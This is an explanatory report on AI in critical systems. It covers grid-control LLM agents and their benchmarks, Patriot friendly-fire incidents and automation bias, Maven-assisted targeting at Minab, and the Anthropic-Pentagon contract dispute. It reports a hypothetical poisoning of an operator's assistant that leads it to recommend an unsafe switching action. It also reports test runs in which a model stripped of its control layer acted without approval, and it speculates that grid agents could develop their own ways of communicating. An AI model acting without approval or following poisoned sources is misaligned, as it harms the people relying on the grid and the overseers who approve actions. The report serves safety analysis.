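All six language models tested completed the cost calculation on a grid with 118 connection points. Five named the same five critical lines and the same worst overload, 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a slightly different list and a worst overload of 165 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found extra stress that the others missed, but they had no reference answer to check it against. An operator who received both figures would have to redo the analysis.

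A sample run in the paper is more instructive than the success rate. The solver reported success, and the checking software gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. But generators were producing 3,868 MW for a demand of 4,242 MW, which is physically impossible without another source of power. The language model was the part of the system that flagged the gap of about 374 MW. It listed possible explanations and recommended checking the inputs. Taking every number from a solver prevents invented figures, but the figures can still be wrong.

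*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to propose actions, and divides the work among five agents. The first lists overloads, out-of-range voltages and disconnected areas. A planning agent, based on a language model, then writes commands to open or close switches, use batteries or cut off some demand, in that order of preference. A third agent applies the commands to a simulated copy of the grid. A fourth recalculates the state of the copy, and if the plan hasn't improved it, undoes the changes and requests a new plan. The fifth writes up the solution.

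Four of the six language models tested as planners, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved every test case, on grids with up to 69 connection points and as many as 29 problems at once. The other two, which were smaller, resolved 63 and 44 per cent. The weakest hardly ever cut off demand, a step that FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio also did not take, and this may be why the model failed in cases where nothing else would work.

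The researchers call Grid-Agent exploratory, and some of its options would not exist in an emergency. For example, the planner could place a battery at any point on the grid. Solutions took under 6 seconds on average with the fastest model and over 16 with the largest ones. Sixteen seconds is quick for an engineer's study, but the cascade in Spain took 24 seconds.

Repeated checking seems to matter a good deal. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar agent that works in a loop, diagnosing a fault, trying a repair and checking the result. A language model given one attempt without this loop fully fixed none of the cases in two of the three test sets and 23 per cent in the third.

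### What the benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks from mid-2026 test agents on grid engineers' everyday work. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the kinds of mistakes the agents made matter more than their scores.

In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), Mylonas, Foti and colleagues had agents look for the pairs of lines that would be most dangerous to lose at the same time. The test grid's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs. An agent could simulate only 80 of them and then had to submit what it thought were the 20 worst. A simple script that picked the pairs carrying the most power found 10.4 of the true worst 20 on average. GPT-5.5 found 6, with large differences between cases, and a random choice found 1.6. Three open models run on local computers averaged fewer than two. One of them came across several dangerous pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs.

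GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by relying on the script's ranking, which was among its tools. Another tool adjusts power stations in advance to make such failures less harmful, but none of the language models used it. These agents could use every tool correctly and still choose a poor strategy, which is hard to spot in a tidy report.

Agents did better on the tasks in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), by Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues. The first task was to repair a computer model of a solar plant whose controls were so aggressive that it failed all eight quality tests. An agent could change four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, typically at the first attempt, by cutting the settings to roughly a tenth of their original values. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

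The second task was to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulation software. Typical completion times ranged from just under 6 minutes to almost 12.

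In the solar repair, the agent had a clear pass mark and could see after each attempt whether it had reached it. An agent searching for dangerous pairs had no such signal and had to decide where to look. *PowerBench* (2026) reports a related weakness in leading models, which did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many of their failures came after they had retrieved the evidence they needed. A grid emergency usually involves many devices and has no pass mark.

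Privacy rules bar sensitive grid data from leaving a utility's own computers, according to *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a different system from GridMind. A utility may therefore have to run a model locally, and the local models did worst in both benchmarks. The gap partly reflects the hardware, since the Qwen model was the largest that the researchers' workstation could hold.

### Checking a proposal against physics

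The usual safeguard prevents the language model from controlling the equipment directly. The model can propose an action, but separate software determines whether to carry it out.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos built an assistant for a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid and enforced its permissions with a layer of ordinary code around the language model. The code runs only approved tools, limits the number of steps, asks an operator for permission before any action with outside effects, and fills in every number from the solver's results. The assistant completed 93.7 per cent of its tasks. All the rules held in 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with deliberately misleading inputs. When the researchers removed the layer, the model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required it.

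That is good evidence for enforcing rules in code instead of relying on a prompt. The layer added at most 16 milliseconds to a request, so speed is a weak reason to leave it out. But it guarantees only that a person is asked for approval. A tired operator who has already approved many proposals may approve the next one without reading it.

A physics check can catch some of what the operator misses. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes software that simulates each proposed command before releasing it, and blocks any that would cut off part of the grid, overload a line, break a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers. Rafy tested it on a 14-point grid, using a random source of commands in place of a language model and setting it to propose unsafe actions most of the time. In 500 trials the source proposed 421 unsafe commands, and the software released none of them. A check of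 the commands' format alone would have let all 421 through, because a dangerous command can be correctly formatted.

Rafy acknowledges that the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same simulation was used both to check commands and to define which ones were unsafe. Rafy therefore also tested the check with an inaccurate simulation. With errors of up to 20 per cent in measured demand, the check accepted 5.6 per cent of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than the simulation assumed, it accepted 30 per cent.

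If the simulation lists a power line's limit as 100 MW but the true limit is 80 MW, the check will approve a command that sends 90 MW through the line. An engineer could set the check to allow only 80 per cent of the listed limit, but it would then refuse many safe commands whenever the listed limit was correct.

Errors can be larger than 20 per cent. The second Ohio line to touch a tree in 2003 was carrying 44 per cent of its rated load. Because the trees had grown so tall, its real limit was less than half the figure in the control system, and a simulation using the official ratings would have shown plenty of spare capacity. Rafy's simulation also leaves out voltage and reactive power, which were central to the blackout in Spain. More complete simulations exist, but each checks only for the dangers its designers chose to include.

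Better simulation also cannot make up for false information about the grid. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) found that a check gives little assurance if it relies on the same wrong data as the agent.

### Two scenarios

Researchers have also imagined ways AI on a grid could go wrong that tests of a single agent would miss. The two scenarios below are hypothetical.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, considers a future smart grid in which many AI agents trade electricity and manage equipment. It identifies four patterns that could emerge without anyone designing them. Trading agents might herd and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Different kinds of agent might react to one another in ways that make the market chaotic. Agents might also develop their own ways of communicating.

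Herding looks the most credible of these. Suppose 100,000 home batteries run the same software, and a sudden drop in price makes each one switch from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5. This would change the balance between supply and demand by 1 GW, as much as the failure of a large power station. Data centres in Virginia have already caused bigger swings because their ordinary backup controls happened to have similar settings. Unspoken collusion is also plausible, because the same sellers meet in electricity markets every day, which gives learning programs more chance to adapt to one another than in most markets. However, the evidence that they would collude still comes from simulations.

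Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator that buys an AI assistant from a vendor to help with incidents and maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, fault reports and notes about the grid, but someone has tampered with one of these sources. During an emergency, it recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. The person on duty, short of time and overloaded with alarms, accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the recovery.

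Most of these events have happened before, though without tampering or an AI assistant. In Ohio, a tree crew reported a real fault but named the wrong line, which misled an operator. Thapa and colleagues recommend tracing where an assistant's information comes from, limiting what the assistant can do and keeping a fallback procedure ready. Operators would also have to practise that procedure without the assistant.

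## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In several of the grid experiments, the last safeguard was a person who had to approve whatever the software proposed. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has relied on the same safeguard in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's software classified targets by rules that programmers had written, not by machine learning.

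### Why the crew has so little time

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it from its flight path and other signs. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop).

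*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for over 35 years, took part in early studies suggesting that the automatic mode did not suit Patriot, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use the mode.

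Ballistic missiles changed that. By the standard projectile formula, a missile fired at a target 150 kilometres away is in the air for about three minutes. Finding and tracking it takes part of that time, and so does the interceptor's flight, so the crew may have only seconds to decide. When Patriots first faced such missiles, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched them to automatic mode. Failing to hit a missile could also be deadly. As Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing*, a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers.

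In 2003 the Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no general role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly worked and the ninth probably did. Crews did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

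### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply, and the crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

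The Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American military's release *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The pilot was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base, but whoever wrote those procedures had not accounted for the Patriots' positions. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

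The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though those codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

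The crew could have prevented the launch by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the symbol had been right, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode, so that the system could select a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

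On 2 April, two F/A-18s were passing near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them to a command centre as an incoming missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The two reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). There was no missile. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, known as "ghost tracks".

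The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, tried to evade it but died within about ten seconds.

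The official summary, as quoted in the NBC News story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is consistent with this. It says that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that this violated proper procedures. An operator could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, a judgement Hawley thinks was made with hindsight. Central Command decided against any punishment.

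Commanders had added a human approval to an automatic system, and the director gave that approval without realising it.

### Four thousand friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days against nine missile engagements, and put the ratio at 4,000 to 1, though it is closer to 4,600 to 1. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile and never misses a real one. At the Board's ratio, it would report four false missiles and one real one for every 4,000 friendly flights. It would identify 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but four out of five of its missile reports would be wrong. The table applies the same reasoning to the totals for the war.

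| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles | Real missiles | Chance that a reported missile is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

If only errors that led to a launch are counted, the real Patriots made two in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005 per cent, which is much better than one in a thousand. Even so, 2 of the 11 targets they fired at were friendly. Counting by flight is crude, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board thought the Patriots might have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

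The proportion of false alarms depends on the numbers of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft as well as on the system's error rate. If an enemy fired 100 missiles while 100 friendly aircraft were flying, a system that mistook 0.1 per cent of aircraft for missiles would report about one false missile for every 1,000 real ones, and a crew would be right to trust the display. The Board said that the largely automatic mode was designed for heavy attacks like that. In Iraq, the crews faced few missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying.

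On 2 April, the crews took the second battery's report as confirmation, but the two batteries' errors were correlated. If two batteries each mistake an aircraft for a missile on one flight in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will mistake the same aircraft only once in a million flights. By the same arithmetic, a missile reported by both would then be real more than 99 per cent of the time. But if interference between the radars caused both errors, the second report added almost nothing, and the chance that the missile was real stayed near one in five.

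### Experiments on automation bias

After the war Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence branch, worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Such trust is hard to measure in combat because nobody knows what a crew would have decided without the machine. In an experiment, researchers can record a person's answer before and after seeing a machine's advice.

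Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task quite close to the Patriot crews'. Their participants were 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a survey in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

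In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, so the rates when it was wrong would be higher. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the public.

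Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap, but don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and neither group believed they were under missile attack.

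The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Experts doing their own jobs seem harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on realistic tasks. Three of the nine also did, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI advice improved results overall but produced automation bias at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the researchers had few cases to analyse.

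### Approving a launch and judging a target

A crew can meet a rule requiring human approval even if it believes everything on its display. Hawley writes that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, developers and users considered it met if "a warm body" was at the console.

To judge a target, an operator needs a way to tell when the computer is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to use it. But nearly everything they knew came from the same radar and rules that had produced the mistake, and the one separate check, the IFF query, had also failed. The tactical director on 2 April also had the authority, but did not accurately understand what the order would do. Their control was nominal, because effective control would have required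 independent information, time to use it, and enough skill to recognise an error.

Automation makes skill hard to maintain because it takes away practice. Operators who mostly watch a screen become slower to notice trouble and worse at dealing with it. Vane described their working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After 1991 the Army had cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced people to the job. Training consisted largely of set drills, which did little to prepare crews for a target the computer had misidentified. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

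### How far the repairs held

The Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon could fix most of this. It recommended repairing the IFF system, which had already performed poorly in training exercises. It also recommended linking batteries to a shared picture of the airspace, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and letting operators control more of the firing process. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Some of these remedies do not depend on anyone's judgement. According to the inquiry, a working encrypted IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, however much the Patriot crew trusted the display.

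Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added checks before a launch and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer, and people still moved to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, crews kept making the same sorts of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

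The fastest remedy was a rule the Air Force imposed after the F/A-18 was lost, barring Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The rule prevented mistakes largely by giving up the defence against those missiles, because permission would often have arrived too late to stop one.

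Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had so little time and information. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the flaw nor covered it in training. Ding blames a development process that consults users only when a design is nearly finished. The testers' knowledge is a good reason to reject Hawley's description of the Tornado's loss as a "normal accident", since Perrow's term refers to interactions that nobody foresaw. But Ding probably underrates the crew's part in the loss, given the inquiry's view that a short delay would have changed the classification.

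More human control would not always help, either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. To tell whether it was climbing or descending, they had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. One of the system's engineers had argued fiercely for a display that showed the rate of change, but without success.

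Armed forces still shoot down friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft hit an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three F-15Es in March. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators partly blamed a lack of joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the ship, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). These cases show that telling friend from enemy remains difficult, though they do not directly test the Patriot repairs.

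### What carries over to AI

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any system that classifies targets, including the AI that now proposes targets for officers to approve. The false confirmation of 2 April could also recur if two batteries used the same model. A learned classifier might well make fewer errors than Patriot's rules did. In the table, cutting the error rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises the chance that a reported missile is real from 18 to 69 per cent. But Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

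Some of the repairs would be harder to make with a neural network. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. Engineers would have to find such a fault in a neural network by testing it, ideally with descending friendly aircraft among the test cases. The AI's explanations of its own decisions may not help much, since Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Safe corridors and working IFF would carry over better, because they give the crew evidence that does not come from the classifier.

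## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war, and the dispute over autonomous weapons

In 2003, a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one target that a computer had classified. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers were using software that proposed targets across the country. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that this software, Palantir's Maven system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

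### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video automatically. The present Maven Smart System handles many more kinds of information. The details of its wartime use are secret, but the general workflow is roughly this:

1. Satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and entries from older intelligence databases arrive in one system.
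2. Image-recognition models mark things that look like launchers, vehicles or military buildings. The software shows them on a map, together with what the databases hold on each place.
3. An analyst examines a marked object and nominates it if it looks like a legitimate target.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or missile could strike it.
5. A commander, usually with advice from a military lawyer, approves or rejects the strike, and a unit carries it out.

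Maven therefore advises an operator and does not fire anything by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

Much of this material is text, which language models help with. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. This distinction matters legally, but it may make little difference in practice if busy officers look mainly where the software points them.

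The main attraction of AI-assisted targeting is speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. The tools also reduce the number of staff needed. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), found that an Army corps using Maven could match the output of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000.

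Use of Maven has kept growing since the strike on the school. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Each system it replaces makes Maven harder to switch off, which is the dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about.

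### The strike on the school

The missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 10:45 a.m. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded there and at a pharmacy next door. Most of the dead were children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

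The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. As of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But within two weeks of the attack, a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school.

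The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which ran the war, in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the findings were then delayed because failures that went back years needed further investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

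### What the press reports blame

Without those findings, almost everything known about the cause comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists. The cause they agree on most is outdated intelligence. American planners believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. This could explain why nobody had updated the entry.

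A more serious allegation is that commanders knew the information might be old. Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The claim that AI contributed to the school strike comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary, overstates their account in its title. The Pentagon has published no such conclusion, and the officials named AI as only one of several causes. According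 to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because if a database lists a school as a naval base, software that retrieves the entry correctly will still propose the school as a target.

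Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Both are probably right, since the last step in Maven's workflow is done by a person, but neither was in a position to know what happened in the targeting cell.

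But people can rely too much on AI even when they make the final decision, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. If an officer checked Maven's proposal for Minab against the same outdated database, the check could not have caught the error. A recent satellite photograph, or a call to someone who knew the town, might have revealed it. The Pentagon has not published which of these checks anyone made, and this is probably its most important omission.

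### Eighty-six seconds per target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, which gives each of them longer:

time per target = (teams at work × 24 hours) / targets per day

| Teams at work at any moment | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 4 | Just under 6 minutes |
| 20 | About 29 minutes |
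| 83 | About 2 hours |
| 400 | 9.6 hours |

The number of reviewers in the Iran war is not public, but Probasco's figures suggest how much it could matter. In teams of five, the 2,000 people of 2003 would make 400 teams, and the 20 people using Maven would make four. This exaggerates the difference, because many of the 2,000 had other work and not all would have been on duty at once. Still, a force that uses AI to cut its targeting staff may also lose people who would have noticed mistakes.

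Suppose 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors. At 100 targets a day, they miss one wrong target every ten days. At 1,000 a day, they miss one every day, even though the software and the reviewers are as accurate as before. To keep the number of missed errors constant at ten times the pace, reviewers would have to catch 99 in 100, with a tenth of the time for each target unless the force hired more reviewers.

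Dividing the day this way probably makes the first day in Iran look more rushed than it was. Armed forces list fixed targets long before a war, so planners may have had months to review many of the 1,000 targets. If Minab was one of these, its entry needed another review after the site changed, rather than more time on 28 February. CNN's sources say that people asked for such a review and were ignored. The calculation applies more directly to targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher that has just fired.

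### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the war began, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, were already in dispute over what the military could do with Claude. The department had used the model since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) that draws on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials there to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

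The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in response, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. On 6 March the department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, but gave them up to 180 days, even though it was treating Claude as a security risk and the country was at war.

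Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had made two parallel designations under different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | District court in California | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic and blocked the wider ban while the case went on |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | The judges left the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude in force for the time being |
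| 27 August | District court in California | Lin struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Three judges upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In August Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The majority in Washington held instead that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"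 as a risk of this kind.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a stronger argument for the Pentagon than the one about sabotage: if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure how the system will behave. Officers would have reason to worry if a model might refuse an instruction halfway through an operation. But this is a reason to buy from another supplier, which *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's ruling allows. It does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for civilian work.

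At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges raised a different concern. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Critics of military AI have similar concerns. If unpredictability and opacity justify excluding Claude, they count equally against a model whose maker accepts every lawful use.

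As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

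The disputed limit would not have prevented the Minab strike. It covers weapons that kill without a human decision, and Anthropic did not object to helping officers who make that decision themselves. A supplier's limit also binds the military only while the military wants that supplier's product, so it is a weak substitute for a rule that covers all suppliers.

### The American rule

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it.

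The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The "appropriate" human judgment it calls for can be a decision made hours before a strike, when a commander sends a weapon into an area and sets what it will search for. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is the department's own policy, its leaders can change it without Congress's approval.

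Maven shows a larger gap. The senior reviews apply to autonomous weapons, and software that proposes targets to an officer is not one, even if the officer approves every proposal. The ordinary law of war still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, regardless of what software they use. A UN mission has reported grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. But such a finding comes after the deaths, and the law does not specify how recent the evidence must be or how long a reviewer should spend on it.

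### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

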